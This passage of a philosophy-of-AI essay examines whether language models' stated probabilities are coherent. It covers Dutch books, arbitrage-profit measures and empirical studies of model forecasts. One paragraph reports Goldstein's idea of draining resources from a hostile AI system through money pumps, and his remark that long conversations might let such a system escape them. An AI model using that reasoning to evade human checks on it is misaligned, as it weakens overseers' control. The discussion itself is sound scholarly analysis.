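| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A ranks above B in the first and third rows, which have a total probability of 0.6. (One sentence of his text gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the two rankings of A and B, but his table gives 0.6 and 0.4.) B also ranks above C with probability 0.6, and C ranks above A with the same probability. Greedy selection therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If the model will pay a little for each exchange, it is open to a money pump.

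This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, with probabilities in place of vote shares. Averaging would again solve the problem, but a ranking contains no numbers to average. If the model assigned utilities to the three actions under each hypothesis, it could choose the action with the highest mean utility, and its choices would be transitive.

### When incoherence is certain

Goldstein gives a general condition in a footnote. Suppose the likeliest probability function has less than half the total weight. Suppose also that the other functions all disagree with one another about A and about B, but agree on a probability for "A or B" that differs from the likeliest function's. Greedy selection must then produce incoherent answers, for the reason the table shows.

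If one function has more than half the weight, however, its answer to every question is the likeliest, so greedy selection reproduces that function, which is coherent. Even when no function has more than half, whether the answers are coherent depends on the figures. If the third function gave 20% for A, 30% for B and 50% for "A or B", the likeliest answers would be 30%, 40% and 70%, which add up. Goldstein can still expose a contradiction by asking whether the likelihood of "A or B" is either 30% or 50%. The likeliest answer is "yes", with probability 0.6, which contradicts the model's other answers but doesn't make its three prices incoherent.

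His claim about preferences is also too broad. He writes that a cycle will appear if a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. But suppose we change the third row of his table to "B, A, C" and keep the four probabilities the same. Greedy selection now chooses B over A, B over C and A over C, which is transitive. He also says that a sampling model is open to a money pump as soon as two rankings have some probability, but the rankings "A, B, C" and "A, C, B" can't produce a three-way cycle. He is right that such a model can lose money, though, because it might pay to exchange B for C in one session and C for B in the next.

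*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices designed to test transitivity in people. The models' choices were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions trained for chat or for following instructions. The versions without that further training are the closest to pure text predictors, so this pattern is some evidence against the claim that next-word prediction makes models incoherent. However, one set of experiments can't rule out cycles among other options.

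### Training a model to report the mean

The argument also requires the model to be uncertain about which number to output. A network could instead average the three functions in an early layer and put all its token probability on "21%". Goldstein thinks that training works against this. A model predicts varied text best by spreading its probability over many continuations, and text about likelihoods is as varied as any other. He adds that training usually includes regularisation, which penalises extreme predictions. He allows that a model without this uncertainty "may be conceptually possible".

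These reasons apply to training on text prediction, but developers then train most models further, with other goals. He calls this later training irrelevant to his argument. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it can change whether the model is uncertain in the way his argument requires.

Suppose that a developer penalises each stated probability by its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If propositions like A turn out to be true 21 per cent of the time, always answering 30% has an average penalty of

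0.21 × 0.7² + 0.79 × 0.3² = 0.174,

while always answering 21% has an average penalty of 0.166, the lowest possible. A model that learned this perfectly would give "21%" a token probability of 1, and would do the same for 25% and 46%. Greedy selection and sampling would then both output coherent answers. The argument doesn't cover such a model, although it is still a next-word predictor. How close real training comes to this is an empirical question.

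A developer could also penalise incoherence directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Isaiah Andrews, 2026) proposes using the arbitrage profit of a model's stated probabilities as the penalty, which the developer can calculate without knowing which events happen. Dragonevskiy trained language models against a program that looked for sure profits, and reports that this cut the profit available from a claim and its negation by a factor of about a hundred. But in half the runs the models became uninformative, and Dragonevskiy had to add a term that rewarded calibration. A model with seven billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent but also almost certain of its answers to most questions, which is little improvement. The experiments also measured the model's token probability for an affirmative answer, not a number that it wrote out, so they don't test the step from the mean to the most likely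 answer.

### Reasoning before the answer

In the examples so far, the model outputs a number directly after the question. Many current systems write out reasoning first. Such a system could list the three functions, weigh them and calculate 21%. This text might leave only one plausible final number. The most likely number directly after the question would then tell us little about the system's final answer.

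Separate sessions can still disagree after reasoning, because their reasoning can differ. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) sampled five passages of reasoning about the same case from a small model, Gemma 12B, and a stronger one, DeepSeek 3.2, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which passage preceded the answer. Some of the uncertainty that Goldstein places in the final number had therefore moved into the reasoning. A system that samples its reasoning could still give probabilities for A, B and "A or B" that don't add up, but the arithmetic of Goldstein's table no longer guarantees this.

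### Giving up semantic coherence

A model could also keep its answers consistent by violating semantic coherence. In the yes-or-no example, greedy selection outputs "no" for both A and B. The model could base its answer to "A or B" on those two answers and give "no" a probability of 1, although semantic coherence requires 0.2. All three answers would then be "no", which is consistent.

Goldstein thinks a model that always predicted "no" to "A or B" would be worse at predicting text. People who accept A usually accept "A or B" too, so if the training text often affirms A and often affirms B, it will often affirm "A or B", and the model would be wrong in all those cases. He concludes that training for accuracy pushes models towards semantic coherence, though he grants that incoherence remains possible.

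Dragonevskiy gives a simple example in which accurate prediction leads to incoherence. Half of a body of text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two tend to write in different styles. Suppose the first author wrote 60 per cent of the formal text and 40 per cent of the informal text. The best possible predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after an informal one. A bettor could buy a $1 bet on the claim for 40 cents in one session, sell it for 60 cents in another, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim was true. The predictor is right to treat style as evidence of who wrote the text, but a user's choice of style is usually no evidence about the claim.

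Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, had already argued that language models are open to Dutch books because they can give different probabilities to sentences with the same meaning. They report that ChatGPT failed to recognise such equivalences. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency across equivalent descriptions as something to check before the probability axioms, because a bet pays out on an event regardless of how the question describes it. A model can therefore give incoherent answers for reasons unrelated to reporting the most likely one, so finding a Dutch book against it doesn't confirm Goldstein's explanation.

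### Questions in a single conversation

Goldstein poses each question in a new session and says that the result can fail when all the questions come up in one conversation, because the text then includes the earlier answers. If the model has already output 30% for A and 40% for B, and is certain of the probability axioms, it can only continue with 70% for "A or B". Coherent answers are then possible in principle, and he suggests that the agent, if there is one, might be the conversation rather than the underlying model.

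He compares this with resolute choice. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might choose A over B and B over C, and then stick with A when offered C. It isn't clear whether this person now has coherent preferences or still has incoherent preferences and is only letting earlier choices override them.

This qualification also weakens a use he sees for the result in AI safety. He suggests that people might be able to take resources from a hostile AI system with repeated money pumps. He adds that short conversations may be safer, because a long one gives a system the chance to make its choices consistent. But a hostile system that kept a record of its trades might escape the pump too.

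### Whether an internal state could be a belief

On interpretationist views like Maher's, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them gives the best explanation of its behaviour. Incoherent choices needn't rule this out, since people make them too. Goldstein describes an organism that maximises expected utility 95 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Expected utility plus noise is still the best account of what it does. For people, the best account may be expected utility plus some specific biases. Goldstein thinks language models are different, because we can already explain their behaviour better by saying that they output text according to their token probabilities.

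A defender of model beliefs can look for credences inside the system rather than in its written answers. Hofweber and colleagues propose, roughly, that a model's credence in A is its probability of answering "is it the case that A?" affirmatively, divided by its total probability of answering either affirmatively or negatively. Other researchers have trained classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a sentence as true. Credences found in either way could be coherent even when the model's written answers are not. If the model is semantically coherent, Hofweber's method automatically gives coherent credences, such as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 in the yes-or-no example.

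Goldstein replies that these states lack the functional role of belief, which on the Humean picture is to produce action together with desire. Token probabilities lead to an output only because that output is likely, without any role for desire. He adds that token probabilities can't be expected utilities, because the probability of "A or B", for incompatible A and B, is the sum of their probabilities, while its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs. His other reason is that the outputs lack the coherence associated with rational action.

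He concedes that a network could in principle develop credences and utilities in its inner layers and use them to set its token probabilities. He illustrates this with a person trapped inside a language model, who has coherent credences but can act only by setting token probabilities. He says this person can't avoid losing money in the casino game. But someone with full control of the token probabilities could give "21 dollars" a probability of 1. The loss is unavoidable only if something forces the probabilities to stay spread out, so the example depends on the same assumption about uncertainty as before.

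Once he has made this concession, his argument depends mostly on the claim that the outputs must be incoherent, so it has that claim's limits too. The way a system picks a word from a distribution doesn't show how the network arrived at the distribution. Researchers can test whether something like belief and desire helped produce the distribution by changing the payoffs and seeing whether the choices change accordingly.

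Smolin and Wilder tried this with nine models and three kinds of question, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For each case, they inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest, including decisions with stated payoffs. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The strongest of three models they examined more closely also changed its decisions roughly as the stated payoffs required. This is evidence that its outputs depend jointly on an estimate of the facts and on what is at stake. However, the payoffs came from the prompt, so the results don't show that the model wanted anything. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant all the results and still deny that the model has beliefs.

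Desire might also come from the software around a model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which keep sentences in a memory that directly affects what they do. It concludes that such agents can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories, though perhaps not those that define both by how human cognition works. A stored sentence that describes the world and another that states a goal can together lead to an action, even though the model inside only predicts words.

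*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) is more cautious than the earlier preprint. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires. Coding agents that divide a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans are evidence in favour. But these agents get their goals from users and start each session without memories, and a small change in wording can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this sensitivity to wording may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they suggest measuring how much a model's strategy in a game changes with the prompt.

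## Incoherence in the probabilities language models state

A researcher can test whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent without first deciding whether the model has beliefs. This kind of test uses the arbitrage profit from a Dutch book to measure how far the answers are from any probability function. The calculation doesn't depend on which events happen, so it also works for forecasts about the distant future.

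### The profit as the smallest correction

The arbitrage profit is the solution to a linear program, a problem of making some quantity as large as possible within limits that are all linear. Write pᵢ for the probability that the model states for event i, and bᵢ for the bettor's stake on that event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. A state is one complete way for the events to turn out. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i is true in state j and 0 if it is false. The bettor chooses stakes that make t as large as possible, subject to

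b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ) ≥ t in every state j, and

|b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The sum in the upper line is the bettor's total gain in state j, so t is a gain the bettor makes whatever happens. The lower line caps the total stake, because otherwise a bettor with any sure profit could double it by doubling every stake.

The largest possible t also equals the largest single change needed to reach the nearest coherent probabilities, a result known as duality.

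One half of the proof that Andrews and Sarkar review uses only expected values. Suppose some coherent set of probabilities, q, differs from the stated probabilities, p, by at most d. If q gives the chances, a bettor with stakes bᵢ has an expected gain equal to the sum of bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ), and no term is larger than |bᵢ| × d. The stakes total at most 1, so the expected gain is at most d. A guaranteed gain can't exceed the expected gain, so the arbitrage profit is also at most d.

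The bettor can reach this limit, as a game between the bettor and an opponent shows. The bettor chooses the stakes, and the opponent chooses a probability for each state to minimize the bettor's expected gain. If the bettor moves first, the opponent puts all the probability on the bettor's worst state, and the bettor gets the arbitrage profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor stakes everything on the event for which the opponent's probability differs most from the stated one, and gains that difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent probabilities that minimize the largest difference. By the minimax theorem, the bettor's expected gain is the same whoever moves first, so the arbitrage profit equals this minimized difference.

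In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example, the model gave probabilities for the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations.

| Return | Stated probability | Nearest coherent probability | Bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4111 | Buys |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | 0.3944 | Buys |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | Sells |

The guaranteed profit is about 0.0111, a third of the gap between the stated probability of the wide range and the sum of the other two. Each figure in the coherent column differs from the stated one by this amount, and the coherent figures add up, apart from rounding. The model answered 11 other questions about this return, but the best set of bets puts no money on them. By duality, a single coherent forecast lies within 0.0111 of all 14 answers.

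The three stated figures are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns. The model probably counted the past days in each range and got totals that disagreed by two days.

### Fourteen questions about one return

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave them 100 stock-days. They withheld the companies' names and set the boundaries between the four ranges of return at −1, 0 and 1. Four ranges can form 14 events, not counting the impossible event and the certain one. The models answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places.

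For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of this. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen this model for most of their work because it looked particularly coherent in early trials on other data. Of the 15 models they tested, it had the lowest mean profit, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199.

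A forecaster that answers 0.5 to all 14 questions gives the four single ranges probabilities that add up to 2, although exactly one range will occur. A bettor who sells it a bet on each range, with a stake of 0.25 per bet, collects 0.5 in total and pays out 0.25, for an arbitrage profit of 0.25. That isn't much worse than the result for Mistral Small 3.2. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's answers about a typical stock could be made coherent by changing each by no more than about a fifth of a percentage point.

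The models differed much less in accuracy. Their mean Brier scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216, where lower is better. A forecaster that knew nothing and gave each range a probability of one quarter would score 0.214 on the 14 questions whatever the return was, so even the most accurate model showed little skill. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means that the two orderings agree completely.

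There are two reasons to be cautious about that correlation. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their profits but only 32 by their accuracy, so the accuracy ranking is uncertain. Several of the models were also trained on data from after the test period. A model that remembered the return would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent, which would raise the correlation without showing that coherence goes with forecasting skill.

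### What raises and lowers the profit

GPT-OSS-120B gave 345,500 of the 365,100 answers in the full study. Andrews and Sarkar used only this model in all the experiments where they changed the prompt or linked the events, so other models may respond differently to these changes.

When the questions covered two stocks, adding 16 events about both stocks together raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Extra questions can't lower the profit, because the bettor can ignore the new prices, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had the four ranges for stock A and four combinations of a range for A with a range for B. In a linked set, all four combinations used the same range for A, so coherence required their probabilities to add up to the probability of that range. In a dispersed set, each combination used a different range for A, and coherence required only that it be no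 more probable than that range. Profits were 0.00097 higher in the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days. This shows that tightly related questions expose more incoherence, but not that the model made larger mistakes on them, because a linked set gives the bettor an extra equation to exploit.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the person requesting the forecast, which might mention that morning's coffee or a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence. The two that increased it most were one expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%.

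A small shift in the answers would be enough to produce an effect of this size. Suppose that a remark moves every answer a twentieth of the way towards 0.7. Each answer would still look reasonable on its own, but the probabilities of the four single ranges would add up to 1.09 instead of 1. A bettor who sold a quarter-unit bet on each range would gain 0.0225, about ten times the usual profit.

Adding useful information to the prompt didn't always reduce the profit. The profit fell when the prompt included the number of past returns in each range, and rose sharply when it instructed the model to count them itself and then apply judgement. This would be expected if miscounting caused some of the incoherence. Adding the company's name raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

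Asking all 14 questions in one query reduced the profit almost to zero and left no more incoherence than rounding would produce. The model can evidently give coherent answers when it receives the whole set at once. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but asking about two loosely related events together made the answers less coherent than asking about them separately.

The incoherence lies mainly in how the answers to different questions relate to one another, and random variation explains little of it. Across five repetitions, 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only modestly. Goldstein traces incoherence to reporting the most likely answer instead of the average, but GPT-OSS-120B's averages are nearly as incoherent as its individual answers, which limits how much of the result his argument can explain.

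### Testing one rule at a time

Earlier studies checked particular laws of probability separately. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them concerning English weather and half politics. They combined the answers into sums that must equal zero for any coherent forecaster, such as

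P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

All four models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's. Sums with as many additions as subtractions were near zero, sums with one extra addition were too high, and sums with two extra additions were off by about twice as much. The larger models made smaller errors.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation from psychology, the Bayesian Sampler. An agent with a coherent underlying probability draws a few mental samples from it and combines them with a prior expectation that favours the middle of the scale. Its average report is then (1 − w) times the underlying probability plus w times 0.5, where w is larger when the agent draws fewer samples. With w = 0.2, the sum above comes to 0.1. A rival theory attributes the pattern to random errors in reading the samples, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish between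 the two. In both theories, the incoherence arises when the agent turns the underlying probability into a report.

The same arithmetic shows why a researcher shouldn't rely on a single rule. If every answer moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, the answers for a proposition and its negation still add up to 1, so a test of negations would not detect the shift.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models' forecasts against ten consistency rules, using questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. It measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee against a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves a price from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the proposition is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. This measure is more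 sensitive to violations near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a proposition and its negation add up to 1.1, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs miss 1 by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit is 0.05 for both pairs, but the profit against the logarithmic market maker is about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when the profit reached 0.01. In each pair of figures in the table, the left is for the website questions and the right is for the news questions. The failure rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The correlations cover all the forecasters, and a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

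| Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| P and not-P sum to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

How well a forecaster followed the rule about conditional probabilities was the best predictor of its accuracy. This may be partly because a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent satisfies the other three rules in the table but fails this one. However, Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they note that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

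They also built a forecaster that repaired inconsistencies in its answers. It generated related questions, found the consistent probabilities that a trader would use to exploit its original answers, and reported the one for the question it had been asked. Repairing for negation made the answers more consistent about negation, but it didn't reliably help with other rules or improve accuracy.

This is disappointing because, as Zhu and Griffiths mention, for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth. In the election example, replacing the credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 with the nearest coherent ones lowers the total squared error by about 0.0033 whoever wins. However, this theorem applies only to the total error over the whole group of questions. The repaired forecaster reported only one answer from each group, and the repair could make that answer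 worse.

A linear program can test all the answers together, without anyone choosing which rules of probability to check. *Revealed Rationality* builds its training penalty on this feature of de Finetti's theorem. If the guaranteed profit is zero, some probability function fits every answer, so no other test can show those answers to be incoherent. (The paper proposes similar tests for choices.) A zero profit doesn't show that answers to other questions are coherent, however, and the penalty treats all the answers in a batch as coming from one agent. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

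### Beliefs and the reports of them

A model's reports could be incoherent even if its beliefs were coherent. Matta, Naphade and Zou point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) that a violation means the model's beliefs are incoherent, the method of measuring them is unfaithful, or both, but doesn't show which. Andrews and Sarkar therefore make no claim about beliefs. If the model in their worked example did miscount by two days, the incoherence may come from the counting and not from any settled opinion about the stock.

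Matta and colleagues compared three measures of a model's confidence in its own answers to factual questions. They asked the model for a number, measured the token probability it gave to "true" when asked to check an answer, and sampled 16 answers to see what fraction agreed. The stated numbers were nearly always close to certainty, whether or not the answers were right. They violated one rule about which claim is more probable only 4.9 per cent of the time, because a model that is almost certain of everything rarely violates such rules. But when the model gave several different answers to the same question, its stated confidences in them added up to far more than 1.

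A model should be no more confident in its answer to a two-step question than in its answer to a version that supplies the first step. For example, it should be no more confident about where the director of *Jaws* was born than about where Steven Spielberg was born. Confidence figures based on agreement between samples were more varied, and they broke this rule 31 per cent of the time. Matta and colleagues conclude that the model itself is incoherent.

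This conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, the paper proposes attributing incoherence to a model's beliefs only when the measure also gives stable results under rewording, and its sampling measure failed that test. Second, the rule assumes that the model knows who directed the film. A model that wrongly thinks George Lucas directed *Jaws* might be sure of Lucas's birthplace and unsure of Spielberg's. It would then be more confident about the two-step question without breaking any law of probability. The 31 per cent may therefore include ordinary factual mistakes.

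### Bets that nobody placed

No model in Andrews and Sarkar's study accepted a bet. The linear program chose the stakes and added up the payoffs on the model's behalf, as the package principle says an agent would. The logarithmic market maker also builds in the principle, because it must accept every trade and prices each proposition separately.

The objection to the package principle doesn't affect the finding about reports. By the duality, a profit of 0.0111 means that every probability function differs from at least one of the stated figures by at least 0.0111. A critic who would never add up the prices of separate bets can accept this, because it is a fact about a list of numbers. The reduction in squared error doesn't depend on betting either. It does involve adding errors across propositions, but the person scoring the forecasts adds them, and the forecaster doesn't have to accept anything.

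The objection blocks the inference from the probabilities a model states to the bets it would accept. Concluding that GPT-OSS-120B would lose money requires assuming that it would trade at its stated probabilities and make every trade in the book. The second assumption is doubtful in a single session, because the model's answers became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the questions together. The agent that Schick and Armendt discuss keeps its three incoherent prices and refuses the package, whereas GPT-OSS-120B gives different prices in that case.

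The assumption that a stated probability is also a betting price has some support for strong models. Smolin and Wilder compared how well they could predict a model's decisions from its stated probability alone and from all its other answers about the same case. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. They also presented equivalent choices as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for errors, and as a bet. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was described as a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this effect. A Dutch book calculated from a weaker model's reports may therefore contain bets that the model would turn down individually, whether or not the package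 principle holds.

### What reports can show that bets cannot

Asking for a probability can separate belief from the value of money in cases where no set of bets would. The civil servant who fears losing her job if the outsider wins makes the same monetary bets as someone who thinks that result likely. If asked how likely it was, she could state her credence of 0.4, and her answer would be evidence about her credence to the extent that she was honest and knew her own mind.

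The size of a bet can likewise reflect habits that have little to do with confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models made predictions and staked play money on them. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked the minimum of one coin on every question in the opening round and bet more in the next. Someone inferring its confidence from the opening stakes would have concluded that it was equally unsure of every prediction.

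An agent can also report probabilities for events on which a bet would be pointless. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, and found mean profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. A bet that settles in ten years is worth little to someone who needs the money now, but they can still state a probability. Stating a probability also leaves the agent's money and obligations unchanged, so unlike buying a bet, it can't change the value of the next bet.

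The disadvantage is that the agent loses nothing by giving a careless or incomplete report. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this without assuming anything about the model's preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured everything the model had inferred about the diagnosis, the decision would add no information about who had the condition. For example, among patients to whom a model gave a 30 per cent chance, those it chose to treat would have the condition no more often than the rest. The decisions did add information about the true diagnosis, though only a little for the strongest models.

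## When separate sessions count as one bettor

A bettor can make a sure profit from people who disagree, even if none of them has made a mistake. Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 in rain and Ben has credence 0.4. A bettor sells Ann a $100 bet on rain for $60, buys the same bet from Ben for $40, and is $20 ahead whether or not it rains. Neither Ann nor Ben is sure to lose, since Ann gains $40 if it rains and Ben gains $40 if it doesn't.

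Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, used pairs like this to criticise Dutch books that are spread over time. One of his targets was the argument for Reflection, the principle that people should endorse their own future credences in advance. In an example of his, a woman suspects that tomorrow she will be too sceptical about A. Let E be the proposition that her credence in A tomorrow will be at most 1/2. Today she has credence 1/5 in E, and credence 3/4 in A on the supposition that E is true. She makes these trades, each at a price she considers fair at the time:

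- Today she pays $1 for a bet that pays $5 if E is true.
- Today she also pays $15 for a bet that pays $20 if A is true, on the condition that the bettor refunds her if E is false.
- Tomorrow, if E is true, she sells the bettor a $20 bet on A for $10.

If E is false, she loses her $1 and gets the $15 back. If E is true, she gains $4 on the bet on E, but she has bought a bet on A for $15 and sold it for $10, so she again loses $1 overall. Her suspicion may be reasonable. Anyone who remembers today's breakfast should expect to be less sure of it in a year, and a similar Dutch book can be made against them.

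Christensen pointed out that a bettor could win the same dollar from two people, one with the woman's credences today and the other with those she will have tomorrow. Disagreement between two people isn't irrational, so the sure loss can't by itself show that changing one's mind is irrational. A Dutch book is evidence of a defect only if there is some reason the credences behind the bets should agree. That reason seems obvious for a single person at a single moment, but not for two sessions of a language model.

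### Two people or one forgetful person

Two sessions are like Ann and Ben in that they share no memory and neither has access to the other's bets. But they run on the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they are also like one person who forgets each purchase before the next offer.

Coherent credences protect even a forgetful person from a sure loss. If she has the credences in the running example, though, she can lose $10 for certain. The loss counts against her credences because she has all three throughout, and would have given the same answer to any one of the bettor's questions whenever it was asked. Ann, by contrast, never had Ben's credence.

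A tester can check a model for this difference by asking every question in every kind of session, always as the opening question. If the model prices the bets at $30, $30 and $50 whatever the wording or format, it resembles the forgetful person. If its price for the same bet changes with the format, its sessions are more like Ann and Ben. GPT-OSS-120B looks like the forgetful person on this test because it mostly repeated its answers word for word when asked again. The resemblance is limited, though, because its answers became almost coherent when it received all the questions at once, and a person with three settled credences would not change them so readily.

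Mahtani describes the traditional bookie as working from a "credence spreadsheet", which lists the agent's claims in one column and a single value for each in the next. The 14 answers about a stock fit into such a spreadsheet because each question had one wording. If a model gives a claim 0.6 in formal English and 0.4 in casual English, it isn't clear what the tester should enter. The average, 0.5, would hide the difference. Two rows would treat the wordings as different claims, although a bet on one pays out exactly when a bet on the other does. Two spreadsheets would treat the model as two agents, and a sure profit against them would then show no more than the profit from Ann and Ben.

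### Deciding on each bet separately

Rabinowicz (2014) suggests in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that ordinary Dutch books, Dutch books over time and money pumps all exploit disunity in decision making. A disunified agent decides on each offer separately, whereas a unified agent makes one choice among all the possible combinations of offers.

An agent that can do the arithmetic and prefers more money to less will not choose the complete book in a unified decision, because refusing every bet is also an option and is better in every state. It may still choose part of the book. The agent in the running example could sell the bet on "A or B" for $50 and refuse the other two, which doesn't guarantee a loss. A book with a single bet doesn't depend on disunity, but an agent that sells a $1 bet on a tautology for 90 cents has either failed to recognise the tautology or doesn't mind losing money.

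Rabinowicz concludes that Dutch books support only the conditional advice that if you decide on your bets one at a time, you had better have coherent credences. Coherence protects such a disunified agent from the losses its disunity could cause. He offers this as an interpretation supported by examples, not as a proven result.

Skyrms showed in 1993 that the woman in Christensen's example can't protect herself from a persistent bettor by finding out in advance which offers are coming and refusing today's bets. A persistent bettor will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today. Suppose this bettor also adds a reward of 10 cents to each bet. Accepting both of today's bets now looks 20 cents better to her than refusing them, regardless of what she does tomorrow. She accepts, and if E turns out to be true she accepts tomorrow's offer as well. She loses 70 cents if E is true and 80 cents if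 it is false.

The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that such a loss shows any irrationality. The woman can't decide today what she will do tomorrow, only predict it, so refusing all three bets is never one of her options, and she never chooses something worse when something better is available. Levi compared her loss to a tax on having certain attitudes. Rabinowicz replies with a case in which she could commit herself today to a plan for both days, but it doesn't occur to her. She then overlooks a better option that is available, as a disunified agent does in an ordinary Dutch book. Levi answered that overlooking an available option is irrational in itself, so the fault lies in how she decides and not in her credences. Rabinowicz thinks this asks too much, since everyone ignores most of the combinations of actions open to them.

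Rabinowicz also thinks that Dutch books over time are more compelling than those with simultaneous offers. A person with three offers on the table would need "artificial blinkers" to consider one and disregard the others. He calls this kind of disunity a theoretical construct, whereas people really do spread their decisions over time. His point about simultaneous offers is plausible for people but not for language models, because a company can run thousands of sessions at once, and each is normally designed to handle one offer without information about the rest. His advice therefore applies especially strongly to anyone who lets separate sessions trade with the same money.

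It is harder to conclude from this that a session is irrational. Levi's objection is strongest here, because a session that receives one offer can't refuse the whole book. Rabinowicz also notes that even a fully rational agent can lose to someone who knows more, so a Dutch book shows irrationality only if the bettor knows no more than the agent. A bettor who has visited three sessions may know nothing extra about the election, but does know three prices and how they fit together, while each session has produced only one. A session would be on equal terms with the bettor only if it could work out what the other sessions would charge.

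Disunity can cost an agent money even when the agent is not incoherent. Rabinowicz discusses a case from Adam Elga about an agent with no precise credence in heads, only a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the same range for tails. It judges each bet by its lowest expected value over that range. A bettor offers it a $25 bet on heads for $10 and a $25 bet on tails for $10. At worst, each bet is worth 0.2 × $25 − $10 = −$5. (Rabinowicz prints −7.5, which is a slip.) If the agent decides on the bets separately, it refuses both and misses a certain gain of $5. If the bets come one after the other and the agent knows this, it can reason that it would buy the second after buying the first, which would secure the gain, so it accepts both. Many probability functions fit the agent's range, so it misses the $5 entirely because it decides separately, not because it is incoherent.

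### A sure loss that depends on bookkeeping

Many agents track their bets only partially. The formula below is an illustration based on the running example, not an established model of how agents bet.

As before, the agent has bought the bet on A for $30. The bet on B is worth $30 to it alone but only $20 as an addition. Let a be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the agent gives to the bets it already holds. With a = 0 it prices every bet as if it held no others, and with a = 1 it takes full account of its holdings. Its price for the bet on B is then

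(1 − a) × 30 + a × 20 = 30 − 10a.

The bettor now buys the bet on "A or B" from the agent. Its price is $50 whatever a is, because the agent puts the same value on that bet alone and on the pair of bets that the sale would cancel out. The agent has paid 30 + (30 − 10a) and received 50. The later payments cancel in every state, so it is sure to lose

60 − 10a − 50 = 10(1 − a).

| Weight on existing bets (a) | Price for the bet on B | Sure loss |
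|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $5 |
| 0.7 | $23 | $3 |
| 1 | $20 | $0 |

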